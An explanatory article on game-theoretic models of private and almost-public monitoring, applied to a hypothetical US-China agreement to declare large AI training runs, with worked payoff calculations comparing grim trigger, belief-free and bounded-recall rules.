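# Almost-public monitoring and intelligence on rival AI programs

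## What is monitoring, and why does an AI agreement depend on it?

Almost-public monitoring is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In it, parties watch each other through separate sources and never see one another's reports, yet are nearly certain that they have all learned the same thing. The economists George Mailath and Stephen Morris developed the concept in papers of 2002 and 2006 on how cooperation can last when nobody enforces it and the evidence of cheating is imperfect. Two rival states that agreed to restrain their AI programs would face that problem. No court could enforce the agreement, and each state would learn about the other's program largely through its own intelligence services, which keep their findings secret.

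Suppose that the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation, and to carry out no such run without monitoring. A training run is the process that produces an AI model: many specialised chips work through a body of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this agreement as a test case for verification, the work of checking that parties keep their promises. Both states may keep training larger models as long as neither does so in secret, and each gets warning of the other's large runs. Daley thinks a government could want this agreement if it expects development to continue and doubts that a small lead would become a lasting one. Under this reference agreement, a state "restrains" when it carries out no large run in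 secret, and "advances" when it does.

If China declares four training runs in a year, Washington cannot tell from the list whether there was a fifth, and Beijing has the same problem with American laboratories. Monitoring is everything a state does to find out whether the other has undeclared runs. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments argued over inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three a year, and Washington wanted seven. They disagreed about other things as well, but the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

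As of early December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China limits AI development. Their September summit set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but neither step restricts which AI systems anyone may train.

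Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. They made verification a central part of it because the parties do not trust each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, describes verification mechanisms that vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

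### What there is to watch

An AI program consists of chips, the data centers that house them, the electricity that runs and cools them, the algorithms that turn computation into a capable model, and the people who know how to put all this together. Specialists call the amount of calculation the chips perform "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

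The reference agreement sets its threshold in compute because compute leaves physical traces. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips working together, along with the power and cooling to support them, and it can produce evidence before the model is finished. Algorithms and know-how are much harder to observe. They also weaken the threshold over time, because a better algorithm gets more capability from the same compute, so a run under the limit may produce the kind of model the limit was meant to cover. Daley therefore defends monitoring training compute in the near term but doubts that it can work permanently.

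States already own many of the tools for this. National technical means, a term from arms control, are a state's own ways of monitoring another from outside, such as satellites and signals interception, which need no help from the state under observation. Wasil and colleagues stretch the term to cover anything a government can do without the other's approval, and they list five methods:

- satellite and other remote imaging, including infrared images that pick up the heat of a data center;
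- reports from whistleblowers;
- estimates of electricity use;
- customs records of chips and other hardware;
- tracking of large payments for AI equipment.

A state can counter each of these detection methods. It might build underground, pump waste heat into a lake, put the data center inside a power plant, buy through shell companies, or make its own chips and so leave no customs record. Even a data center in plain view gives little evidence of whether the state is complying, because the same cluster can serve customers, do permitted research or train a model in breach of the agreement, and these uses may look alike from above.

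Inspectors inside the building could determine more. But Daley, drawing on the work of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, points out that access that reassures one side can also show it where the other is vulnerable. An inspector who checks how a cluster has used its chips may also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work. The more a government fears this, the less access it grants, so its rival has to rely more on what it can collect from outside.

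### How the threat of a response sustains restraint

Game theorists use repeated games to study why either state would keep such an agreement. In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice again and again and can respond to what happened before. Mailath and Morris (2006) use the payoffs below in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*. They call the two actions *e* and *n*, which correspond to "restrain" and "advance" in the AI case. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

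| | China restrains | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **United States advances** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the prisoners' dilemma. If the two states met only once, each would do better by advancing, whatever the other did. Advancing yields 3 instead of 2 against a rival that restrains, and 0 instead of −1 against a rival that advances. Both would therefore advance and get 0, though both could have had 2 by restraining. The numbers rank the outcomes from best (advancing alone) to worst (restraining alone). They have no unit and do not estimate what a secret training run is worth.

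Repetition changes the sum, because a state that advances today can lose tomorrow's cooperation. How much that loss weighs depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period relative to this one. Take δ = 0.9. A payoff of 2 in the next period then counts as 1.8 today, and a payoff of 2 in the period after that as 1.62. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that the game will soon be over. If there were one chance in ten each period that some breakthrough would end the contest for good, δ could not exceed 0.9 even for a government of perfect patience. (Whether the AI rivalry repeats in this way at all is open to dispute.)

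Suppose both states follow a simple rule that theorists call grim trigger, which is to restrain until the first sign of cheating and advance in every period after it. Assume for now that each sees exactly what the other does. Permanent restraint is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on, which adds up to 20. A state that cheats gets 3 at once and 0 in every later period, for a total of 3. Restraint would still be the better choice if the states were much more impatient, as long as δ stayed above one third.

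The threat is also believable. Once both states are advancing, a state that returned to restraint on its own would get −1 instead of 0, so neither has a reason to do so. Because each side carries out the punishment in its own interest, the agreement needs no judge or police, but it does need each state to find out when the other has cheated. Otherwise cheating would go unpunished, and the threat would not deter it. Each state also needs to find out quickly. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are early as well as reliable, and Daley points out that if a regime discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

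### What each side knows, and what it knows of the other's knowledge

The calculation above assumed perfect monitoring, in which every party sees what every other party did. No intelligence service provides that. At the end of each period, a state's monitoring gives it a reading, which game theorists call a signal, of whether the two sides are keeping the agreement. The reading can be wrong in either direction. A busy commercial data center may look like a secret training run, and a real secret run split among several small sites may go undetected.

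A simple version allows two readings, "good" and "bad", with chances that depend on what both states have done:

| What the two states did | Chance of a good reading | Chance of a bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrained | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One advanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both advanced | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Mailath and Morris leave these chances as the letters *p*, *q* and *r*. The values here are illustrative and do not describe any real intelligence service. With these values, honest conduct produces a false alarm one time in ten, a lone cheat escapes notice half the time, and two secret programs are easier to notice than one. A state knows its own conduct, so a bad reading after it has shown restraint suggests, but does not prove, that the rival cheated. The state's payoff gives it no further evidence, because in the model what a party receives in a period depends only on its own action and its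 own reading. The payoff table shows averages of these amounts.

Under imperfect public monitoring, all parties get the same reading, which may be wrong, and they all know that the others get it too. An AI agreement could create something close to this. Daley imagines a jointly governed technical secretariat that would collect authenticated records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If it published one finding each period, Washington and Beijing would both see the same finding, even if it was wrong.

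Grim trigger still works on such evidence, at a cost. Both states now restrain until the first bad reading. With the chances in the table and δ = 0.9, the value *V* of starting out in cooperation satisfies

*V* = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × *V*,

where one 0.9 is the discount factor and the other is the chance that the reading is good and cooperation goes on. That gives *V* ≈ 10.5. A state that advances in the first period gets 3 immediately and keeps a half chance of escaping notice, which makes 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10.5, or about 7.7. Restraint remains the better choice. Mailath and Morris give the general condition, δ > 1/(3*p* − 2*q*), and here the bar comes to about 0.59. Under perfect monitoring it was one third, so poorer evidence demands more patience.

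It also cuts the value of the agreement by about half, from 20 to 10.5, because false alarms end cooperation even when nobody cheats. With one bad reading in ten, cooperation is more likely than not to have ended within seven periods. Both governments could work out that the alarm was false, since each knows that the other had every reason to restrain. They still have to respond, because if they let bad readings pass, advancing would carry no penalty and the reason to restrain would be gone. A milder rule could punish for a while and then restart cooperation, but any rule of this sort has to penalize bad readings to some degree.

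The arrangement holds because both states respond to the same reading in the same period. When the reading is bad, both stop restraining at once, so neither gets −1 while the other gets 3. Private monitoring removes that guarantee because each side gets its own reading and does not see the other's, as is normal when two intelligence services watch each other's countries. Better satellites would not necessarily restore it. They make readings more accurate, meaning that they match what was really done more often, but the guarantee depends on correlation, meaning how often the two sides' readings match each other. Two governments that rely on the same misleading photograph have perfectly correlated readings that are both wrong. Two governments with excellent but separate sources will each be wrong now and then, usually at different times. With separate sources, a government that gets a bad reading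 does not know whether its rival got one too, so it cannot tell whether the rival is about to advance or will go on restraining.

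## Why can cooperation fail when each side sees only its own evidence?

Suppose Washington and Beijing both follow grim trigger, but each now gets a separate intelligence reading and acts on it alone. The chances of a good or bad reading are the same as before, and the errors are independent, so a false alarm in Washington makes one in Beijing neither more nor less likely. Both states restrain in the first period, but at its end the United States gets a bad reading. Under grim trigger, it should now advance permanently.

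Washington has reason to hesitate after a bad reading, because it expected China to restrain and the reading is probably a false alarm. If it is, both states restrained, and China's own reading was good with probability 0.9. After a good reading, China will continue to restrain and will not expect an American response. If the United States advanced, it would start a conflict over a Chinese advance that probably never happened.

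The table gives each choice's total value to the United States when δ = 0.9 and China follows grim trigger. "Lets it pass" means the United States treats this one reading as good and returns to grim trigger afterwards.

| After a bad reading, the United States | China's reading was good (chance 0.9) | China's reading was bad (chance 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| lets it pass | 8.47 | −1.82 | 7.4 |
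| advances for good | 5.45 | 0 | 4.9 |

If Washington advances, it gets 3 instead of 2 at first, but Beijing has an even chance of noticing in each period, and after that both get 0. Washington therefore does better to ignore the bad reading. Beijing can work this out, so it knows that a bad reading in Washington has no consequences and that it could advance in every period and get 3 instead of 2. Washington can draw the same conclusion about Beijing. Neither side's threat is credible, so the threats no longer give either side a reason for restraint.

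The table would be the same after a good reading. When errors are independent, the American reading carries no information about the Chinese one, so Washington puts the probability that China will show restraint next at 0.9 either way. Yet grim trigger requires Washington to continue its own restraint after a good reading and abandon it after a bad one.

After a bad public reading, Washington could be sure that Beijing was about to advance too. If each side sees only its own reading and Washington's is bad, the chance that Beijing is about to advance is only 0.1.

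Washington dismisses a bad reading, even though one is five times as likely after a lone cheat as after honest conduct, because evidence can only strengthen a suspicion that already exists. If the rules contain no element of chance and each side is sure that the other follows them, the probability of cheating is zero before the reading and stays zero afterwards. Three false alarms in a row would occur once in a thousand times, but Washington would still have to attribute them to noise. The central step of the proof in *Lecture 8* (Wolitzky, 2024), part of a graduate course at MIT, is that noise is the only explanation the rules allow, however unlikely it may be.

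### What the negative results assume

The economist Hitoshi Matsushima published the first result of this kind in *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991). In Matsushima's example, the players can do nothing better than repeat what they would do if they met only once, which in the prisoners' dilemma means advancing every time. Wolitzky gives a general version, with these assumptions:

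- the two sides' errors are independent;
- every reading can occur, whatever the two sides do;
- neither side randomizes;
- neither side acts differently on two sets of evidence that lead it to expect the same of its rival.

The list does not include accuracy. Grim trigger works if every reading is right, and restraint is then worth 20 to each state. But if readings are right 999 times in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the argument applies and each state gets 0.

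Cooperation can also fail when punishments never end. *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private* (Compte, 2002) studies a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which players who start to defect never go back to cooperating. If the players are patient enough, any such equilibrium gives them little more than each could secure without the other's cooperation, which is 0 in the running example. Patience normally helps cooperation, but here it hurts because a patient state has more to lose by ending cooperation that is probably still intact, and so is less willing to carry out its threat.

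Both results depend on assumptions that theorists soon began to remove one at a time. Compte (2002), in *On sustaining cooperation without public observations*, found that patient players can come close to full cooperation if a player who defects cannot reverse course for a long time. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, dropped the assumption that every reading can occur whatever the players do. In Kosenok's model, two firms in a cartel each see only their own price, and some prices are so low that only cheating can explain them. A firm that sees such a price cannot start a joint punishment at once, because its rival does not know what it has seen. But it can raise its own output in the next period, and its rival then learns that the punishment has begun. This lets the firms sustain full collusion. The equivalent for an AI agreement would be evidence that no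 honest program could produce, such as a stolen record of the undeclared run itself. The argument also does not apply when the two sides' readings nearly always match, because a state that gets a bad reading can then infer what its rival has read.

### Threats that rest on doubt

If a state ignores bad readings because it is sure its rival is cooperating, one remedy is to make it less sure. Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, used this idea to show that nearly full cooperation is possible when errors are rare, players are patient and the payoffs meet a certain condition. Bhaskar and Obara (2002), in *Belief-based equilibria in the repeated prisoners' dilemma with private monitoring*, removed the condition on payoffs.

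Each state secretly chooses at random whether to follow grim trigger or to advance from the start. After the first period, a bad reading suggests that the rival chose to advance. After a long run of good readings, that is no longer plausible, but the rival may have had a false alarm in the previous period and begun to respond. When errors are rare, this is about as likely as a fresh error in the state's own reading. In both cases, a bad reading now lowers the chance that the rival will restrain next, so a response can make sense.

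The lottery has to leave each state indifferent between its two options, or it would simply pick the better one. Take δ = 0.9 and readings that are almost never wrong. Against a rival that follows grim trigger, following it too is worth 20 and advancing from the start is worth 3. Against a rival that advances from the start, the two options are worth −1 and 0. If π is the chance that the rival follows grim trigger, indifference requires

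20π − (1 − π) = 3π,

so π = 1/18. Each state would have to begin by cheating seventeen times out of eighteen. More patience makes this worse, in line with Compte's result.

Bhaskar and Obara avoid the problem by splitting the game into sequences. With ten sequences, periods 1, 11, 21 and so on form the first, and periods 2, 12, 22 and so on form the second. Each state treats every sequence as a separate game with its own lottery and punishments. Moves in the same sequence are ten periods apart, so the effective discount factor drops to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At that discount factor, π rises to about 0.93, and each state averages about 1.8 per period out of a possible 2.

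In practice, a government would need to keep ten separate records on its rival. A bad reading in March might require it to cheat the following January, even though it kept its word in all the months between. The construction also requires errors to be rare, but the intelligence service in the running example misses half of all lone violations.

### Keeping the rival indifferent

Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, found another solution in 2002. They kept the errors independent but dropped the assumption that a state ignores evidence that does not change its expectations. Theorists call the result a belief-free equilibrium. Heller (2017) explains in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* that a player's rule in such an equilibrium would remain a best reply even if the player secretly learned everything the opponent had observed, so the player does not need to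 guess how the other side reads the evidence.

Wolitzky's lecture builds such an equilibrium in steps, and the same steps work with the payoffs used here. In the first step, readings are perfect and δ = 0.9. The United States is in one of two modes. In the good mode, it restrains. If it sees China advance, it switches to the bad mode with probability 1/18 and otherwise stays in the good mode. In the bad mode, it advances. If it sees China restrain, it returns to the good mode with probability 1/18.

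For China, an American government in the good mode is worth 20, and one in the bad mode is worth 0. A switch between modes that takes effect next period is therefore worth 18 today. If China advances while the United States restrains, it gains 1 now but has a 1/18 chance of losing 18. If it restrains while the United States advances, it loses 1 now but has a 1/18 chance of gaining 18. It breaks even in both cases. Because China does equally well whether it advances or restrains, it is willing to follow the matching rule, which makes the United States indifferent too. If both begin in the good mode, they restrain in every period.

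A small error rate changes the required odds only slightly and reduces cooperation very little. The rough readings in the running example make cooperation harder. A lone cheat escapes notice half the time, so each bad reading has to bring a heavier penalty, and at δ = 0.9 the penalty under this simple two-mode rule cannot be heavy enough. The rule works only when δ is at least about 0.95. At δ = 0.98, a state responds to a bad reading with probability 0.20 and forgives after a good one with probability 0.41, and two states that start in the good mode average 1.75 per period.

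Later work went much further by proving folk theorems, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved the folk theorem for the prisoners' dilemma with independent errors, with no condition on the accuracy of monitoring. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring*, extended it to nearly all games with a finite number of players and actions, provided that monitoring is almost perfect. Their players do not need to communicate.

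### Would anyone follow such rules?

Belief-free equilibria are possible because each state is indifferent between following the rule and breaking it, so it gains nothing by deviating. Most doubts about these equilibria arise because an indifferent state also has no reason to comply.

Heller asks what would happen in a large population whose members meet in pairs and gradually copy whatever does well. Suppose everyone follows a belief-free rule like the one above, except for a few newcomers who always advance. Against the majority, the newcomers do as well as anyone else, since all conduct earns the same against that rule. Against each other they get 0, while a member of the majority who meets a newcomer sometimes restrains and gets −1. The newcomers therefore earn more overall, and their conduct spreads until everyone advances. Heller proves that in the prisoners' dilemma every belief-free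 equilibrium fails this test, except the one where both sides always defect. Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria also fail it, because advancing from the start is one of the options in their lottery. Heller leaves open whether some undiscovered arrangement could produce stable cooperation from independent readings.

The result is weaker as a prediction about states, because two governments are not a large population and neither will be replaced by a more successful copy. But a version of the problem remains with only two players. Suppose Beijing thinks there is one chance in a hundred that Washington has abandoned the rule and will advance from now on. Beijing does equally well whatever it chooses if Washington is still following the rule, but it does better by advancing if Washington has abandoned it. Even this small suspicion is therefore enough to make Beijing advance.

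Small differences in what governments want can have the same effect. *(Ab)using Indifference* (Barton, 2026) assumes that each player's payoffs include a small element that the other cannot observe. For example, a minister might be slightly keener on a new training run this month than last. If the state is otherwise indifferent between its options, that preference decides what it does, and the reading has no influence. Barton proves that no belief-free equilibrium can then sustain cooperation if the readings are independent. Mailath and Morris (2006) had a similar worry about equilibria that require players to randomize differently in situations with identical payoffs, which they called "arguably implausible".

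Defenders of these equilibria have some answers. Heller cites a proof that belief-free equilibria are, with rare exceptions, the only ones to survive small mistakes about how the monitoring works. This is an advantage when neither government knows the error rate of the other's intelligence service. Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria cope better with private preferences. Neither government has to choose at random in them if each is unsure what sort of leadership it faces, and such doubt is plausible.

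Experiments suggest that people don't closely follow either the unraveling argument or its cures. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) had people play a repeated prisoners' dilemma, some with correlated readings and some with independent ones. Many of those with correlated readings took the correlation into account, but they cooperated no more than the others, because players with independent readings were more lenient. In an earlier experiment that Heller describes, players retaliated more severely when their readings were more accurate, whereas the belief-free rule requires the opposite. At δ = 0.98, a player following the rule responds to one violation in 98 when readings are perfect, and to one bad reading in five when they are as rough as in the running example.

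Cooperation on private evidence is therefore possible, and the theorems that prove it for patient players are quite general, but the strategies they rely on are hard to carry out. Under the belief-free rule, a president with a fresh report of a secret Chinese training run would have to let a random draw decide whether to start an American one. The odds would have to match Beijing's true payoffs, which Washington can only estimate. The president would gain nothing by obeying the draw, and Beijing could not check whether the president had obeyed it, because it sees neither the report nor the draw.

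## When is private evidence close enough to public?

When the two sides' errors are independent, Washington cannot infer from a bad reading what Beijing has read. But if both intelligence services work mostly from the same commercial satellite images and tend to misjudge the same ones, a false alarm in Washington usually comes with one in Beijing, and both governments know it. Monitoring is still private, because neither government sees the other's reports. Mailath and Morris asked how similar the two sets of readings must be for rules written for public readings to work again.

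### The definition

Mailath and Morris compare the private game with an imaginary public one in which both sides get the same reading. The private readings can take any form, so Washington might have a thermal image and Beijing an informant's report. Each side therefore has a function that translates its private reading into a value of the public reading, which is "good" or "bad" in the running example. A private reading that fits neither value counts as uninterpretable.

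Write *f*₁ for the American function, *f*₂ for the Chinese one, *a* for what the two states actually did, and *ρ*(*y* | *a*) for the chance of the public reading *y* after *a*. The private readings are ε-close to the public ones if, for every *a* and every *y*:

- the chance that both sides translate their readings into *y* is within ε of the public chance, |Pr(*f*₁ = *y* and *f*₂ = *y* | *a*) − *ρ*(*y* | *a*)| ≤ ε;
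- a side whose own reading translates into *y* believes with probability at least 1 − ε that the other side's does too, which for an American reading *ω*₁ means Pr(*f*₂ = *y* | *a*, *ω*₁) ≥ 1 − ε.

Monitoring is almost public when both conditions hold for a small ε and the payoffs are close to those of the public game. The table applies this definition to two pairs of intelligence services in a period when both states exercised restraint.

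| What the two sides read | Mostly shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| both good | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| both bad | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| only the United States bad | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| only China bad | 0.01 | 0.09 |

All four services are equally accurate, each giving a false alarm in one honest period out of ten. The chance that both sides read "good" is also similar for the two pairs. It would be 0.9 under public monitoring, and the two columns differ from that by 0.01 and 0.09. The pairs differ much more in how sure a state that has read "bad" can be that its rival has too. With mostly shared errors it can be 90% sure (0.09 out of 0.10), but with independent errors only 10% sure. If the mismatch rate of the first pair stays the same whatever the states do, that pair is ε-close to public monitoring for ε = 0.1. The second pair is hardly close at all, since it needs ε = 0.9.

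The definition requires the readings to be correlated, but it doesn't require them to be accurate. Mailath and Morris assume that every public reading can occur whatever the players do, so even the public benchmark is sometimes wrong. If the errors are independent, greater accuracy moves the readings further from the definition. For example, if each service cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, a state with a bad reading would be 99% sure that its rival had a good one, up from 90%.

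### Being sure that the other side is sure

Washington's confidence about what Beijing has read is only part of what coordination needs. Beijing will advance only if it expects Washington to advance, so Washington also has to consider what Beijing believes about Washington's reading, and so on up. The confidence condition settles all these layers at once, through an idea from Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. They call an event *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. (This *p* is a level of confidence and has nothing to do with the chance *p* of a good reading.)

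As Mailath and Morris restate their definition, private readings are ε-close to public ones exactly when, for each value *y*, the event "both sides have read *y*" is (1 − ε)-evident and has nearly the probability that *y* has when readings are public. With the mostly shared errors in the table, "both have read bad" is 0.9-evident, so whenever it happens, Washington and Beijing are each at least 90% sure that it has. Each is therefore also at least 90% sure that the other is at least 90% sure, and the same bound holds at every higher layer. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, describe this unending chain of beliefs as a natural version of "almost common knowledge".

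Common belief can be absent even when two readings hardly differ. In an example that Kajii and Morris discuss, two people each observe a number on a circle, and the numbers differ by at most a tiny margin. The event in question is that both numbers fall in a certain arc. Someone whose number is at the edge of the arc thinks there is only a one-half chance that the other number is inside. People near the edge are therefore unsure, people slightly further in cannot be sure that the other person is sure, and each further layer of belief holds on a smaller part of the arc, until no part remains. For any level of confidence above one half, the event never becomes common belief if the margin is small but positive. If the margin is exactly zero, the event is common belief whenever it is true.

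Suppose two agencies estimate the number of chips at a site to within 1%, and their governments treat anything above 10,000 as a bad reading. An agency with an estimate of 10,001 has little idea whether the other's estimate was also above 10,000. It could treat a band of estimates around 10,000 as uninterpretable, but it would then have the same doubt about estimates near the edges of the band. The definition suits readings that fall into a few clearly separate groups, because each side can then usually tell how the other classified its reading.

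Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, turned this difficulty into a general negative result. Pęski assumes that there are infinitely many possible readings, with no way to split them into two groups that lead to clearly different beliefs about the rival. Each player sorts its past into finitely many categories, and small random shocks alter what each player wants in every period. Some readings with almost the same implications must therefore fall into different categories. Because the shocks make conduct change only gradually with beliefs, conduct cannot differ sharply between those readings, and it ultimately cannot depend on the readings at all. In every period, players act as they would if they met only once, so in the running example both advance.

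Readings of this sort can be as close to public as one likes on average and still fail the confidence condition, because a few rare readings leave a player with no idea what the other saw, or even convinced that the other saw something different. Pęski notes that if the number of possible readings is finite, a small enough average gap guarantees confidence after every reading. A milder version of the result still applies in that case. Conduct comes closer to the one-shot outcome as the readings become more finely graded and a player uses fewer categories.

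### Why rules with short memories survive

The main positive result is Theorem 1 of Mailath and Morris's 2006 paper. It covers strict equilibria of the public game, in which each side would lose by departing from its rules. The rules must also have bounded recall, meaning that conduct depends only on the last *L* readings. For each such equilibrium, there is some ε above zero such that the same rules are an equilibrium of every private game that is ε-close to the public one. Each side applies the public rule to its own translated readings. The payoffs are as close as one likes to those of the public game when ε is small enough.

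The proof starts from the public game, where every departure from the rule lowers a state's expected payoff. A rule that looks at only *L* readings distinguishes a finite number of situations, so the smallest of these losses is above zero. In the private game, a state cannot be certain what its rival will do next, but the rival's conduct depends only on the rival's last *L* readings. When ε is small, the state is nearly sure that these match its own, so its expected payoffs differ only slightly from those in the public game. Once that difference is smaller than the smallest loss, departing still lowers the state's expected payoff.

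Uninterpretable readings need an extra step. Mailath and Morris first fix arbitrarily what each side does after such a reading, then check that the rule is still optimal after every other reading, which it is because uninterpretable readings are rare. They then let each side choose its best response to the uninterpretable readings. The result is an equilibrium that agrees with the public rule wherever the last *L* readings are all interpretable.

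Without bounded recall the argument fails, because one early mismatch can leave the two sides following different instructions indefinitely. Under grim trigger, for example, a single bad reading in the first period still determines what a side does a hundred periods later. Under bounded recall, *L* matching readings in a row return the two sides to the same instructions, whatever happened before. But the longer the memory, the more closely the readings must match. If readings match in 99% of periods, the last twelve all match about 89% of the time, and the last fifty only about 61%.

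The limit on memory applies only to the rule, so each government can still keep complete archives and use them to plan a violation. Mailath and Olszewski (2008) stress in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* that the equilibrium must also withstand violations planned this way.

### A rule with one period of memory

The theorem guarantees that some ε is small enough, but it doesn't give the size, which depends on the rule. The illustrative calculation below finds that size for the running example, using about the simplest rule that responds to evidence: restrain in the first period and after any good reading, and advance after any bad one.

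Begin with public readings and δ = 0.9. Let *G* be the value to each state when the last reading was good and *B* the value when it was bad. Then

*G* = 2 + 0.9 × (0.9*G* + 0.1*B*)

*B* = 0 + 0.9 × (0.3*G* + 0.7*B*),

which gives *G* ≈ 16.09 and *B* ≈ 11.74. A good reading is worth about 4.35 more than a bad one. After a good reading, a state that cheats gains 1 immediately but raises the chance of a bad reading from 0.1 to 0.5, and this costs it 0.4 × 0.9 × 4.35, or 1.57. After a bad reading, a state that restrains on its own gives up 1 and raises the chance of a good reading from 0.3 to 0.5, which brings back only 0.78. Each state therefore strictly prefers to follow the rule in both situations.

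For other values, the rule is a strict equilibrium if

δ(3*p* − 2*q* − *r*) > 1 and δ(p + 2*q* − 3*r*) < 1.

The first inequality makes cheating unattractive after a good reading, which here requires δ above 0.714. The second makes a state willing to carry out the punishment. Because *p* + 2*q* − 3*r* is exactly 1 here, the second inequality holds for every δ below 1, but the margin shrinks to zero as states become more patient and δ approaches 1. If the chance of a good reading after both had advanced were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the rule would fail at δ = 0.9, because punishment would last longer and a state would prefer to restrain alone to restore cooperation sooner.

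Punishment often lasts longer than one period. When both states advance, the next reading is bad seven times in ten, and then both advance again. On average, a spell of restraint lasts ten periods and a spell of advancing lasts a little over three. Cooperation resumes when monitoring misses both secret programs at once. Both states get the same reading, so they restart together. The agreement is worth 16.09 to each state, or about 1.61 per period out of a possible 2. Grim trigger on the same public evidence was worth 10.5, or about 1.05 per period.

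The United States has now read "bad" and, because readings are private, does not know what China has read. The table gives the total value of each choice to the United States if it follows the rule from the next period on.

| After a bad reading, the United States | China also read bad | China read good |
|---|---|---|
| advances, as the rule requires | 11.74 | 15.52 |
| restrains | 11.52 | 16.09 |

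After Washington reads "bad", advancing is better by 0.22 if China has also read "bad", and restraining is better by 0.57 if China has read "good". Washington therefore carries out the punishment if the chance that China has read "good" is below 5/18, or about 28%. Above that figure it ignores the reading, as it did when errors were independent. After a good reading, Washington restrains as long as it gives China at least a 28% chance of restraining, so it can restrain even with considerable doubt that China will.

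The table uses the values from the public game, so it leaves out mismatches in later periods. If mismatches are equally common whatever the states do, they lower all four entries by the same amount, and the break-even point does not move.

When both states restrain, each gets a bad reading in 10% of periods. The chance that only the American reading is bad must therefore stay below 5/18 of 10%, or about 2.8%. The same limit applies to the chance that only the Chinese reading is bad, so the two readings must match in more than 94% of periods. If the readings are equally accurate but independent, each kind of mismatch occurs in 9% of periods, over three times the limit. With the mostly shared errors in the earlier table, each kind occurs in 1% of periods, so the rule works, and the agreement is worth 16.02 to each state instead of 16.09.

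Each government strictly prefers to follow this rule, so none has to randomize. With the 1% mismatches, following the rule is better by about 0.56 after a good reading and by about 0.14 after a bad one, in units where the immediate gain from cheating is 1. A minister's passing enthusiasm for a new training run, which ruins a belief-free equilibrium, makes no difference here unless it is larger than these margins. The rule comes closest to failing after a bad reading, when a government has to punish and the margin is thin.

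### Patience and accuracy tighten the requirement

The limit of 5/18 holds only for δ = 0.9. For other values of δ, the rule works only if the chance that the rival has read "good" after a state's own bad reading is at most 2.5(1 − δ)/δ. That limit is 62.5% at δ = 0.8, about 13% at δ = 0.95, and about 5% at δ = 0.98. A more patient state cares more about restarting cooperation, so even a small chance that its rival is still showing restraint is enough to keep it from punishing. Compte's negative result depends on a similar effect.

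More accurate services also reduce the tolerance for mismatched readings. Suppose each side's false alarms fell from 10% to 1% of honest periods, with everything else unchanged. With public readings, this greater accuracy would raise the rule's value to about 1.95 per period, well above 1.61. But with private readings, a state would carry out the punishment only if the chance that its rival had read "good" were below about 3.6%. Since bad readings would be rare, each kind of mismatch could occur in no more than about 0.04% of periods, or one in 2,700, so almost every false alarm would have to be shared under this rule.

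The governments do not need to know δ exactly. With 1% mismatches of each kind, the rule works for any δ from about 0.72 to 0.96. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) look for rules that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors, because players seldom know precisely how long a contest will last or how patient everyone is. Most randomized rules fail this test, since the future rewards that keep a player indifferent between two actions have to match its discount factor exactly. With independent private readings, permanent defection is the only behavior that passes in the prisoners' dilemma. With public readings, rules that use no randomization can pass. The one-period rule passes in its public form, but it fails once there is a fixed rate of mismatch, because the mismatch rate it can tolerate shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

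### How much cooperation short memories allow

Part of the cooperation lost under the one-period rule would be lost with any length of memory. Cheating raises the chance of a bad reading by 0.4, so a bad reading must reduce a state's payoff from future cooperation by at least 2.5 to cancel an immediate gain of 1. Honest states get a bad reading one period in ten, so they lose at least 0.25 per period. On this public evidence, no rule without private randomization can give the two states an average of more than 1.75 each. Under the one-period rule, a bad reading reduces the future payoff by 3.9, which is more than is necessary for deterrence, and the average is 1.61. Under grim trigger, the reduction is about 9.5.

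Both states bear the loss because a reading of "good" or "bad" cannot show which of them cheated. Cavounidis and colleagues argue, for the same kind of two-valued evidence, that when nobody can tell which player to suspect, punishment has to destroy value instead of moving it from the suspect to the victim.

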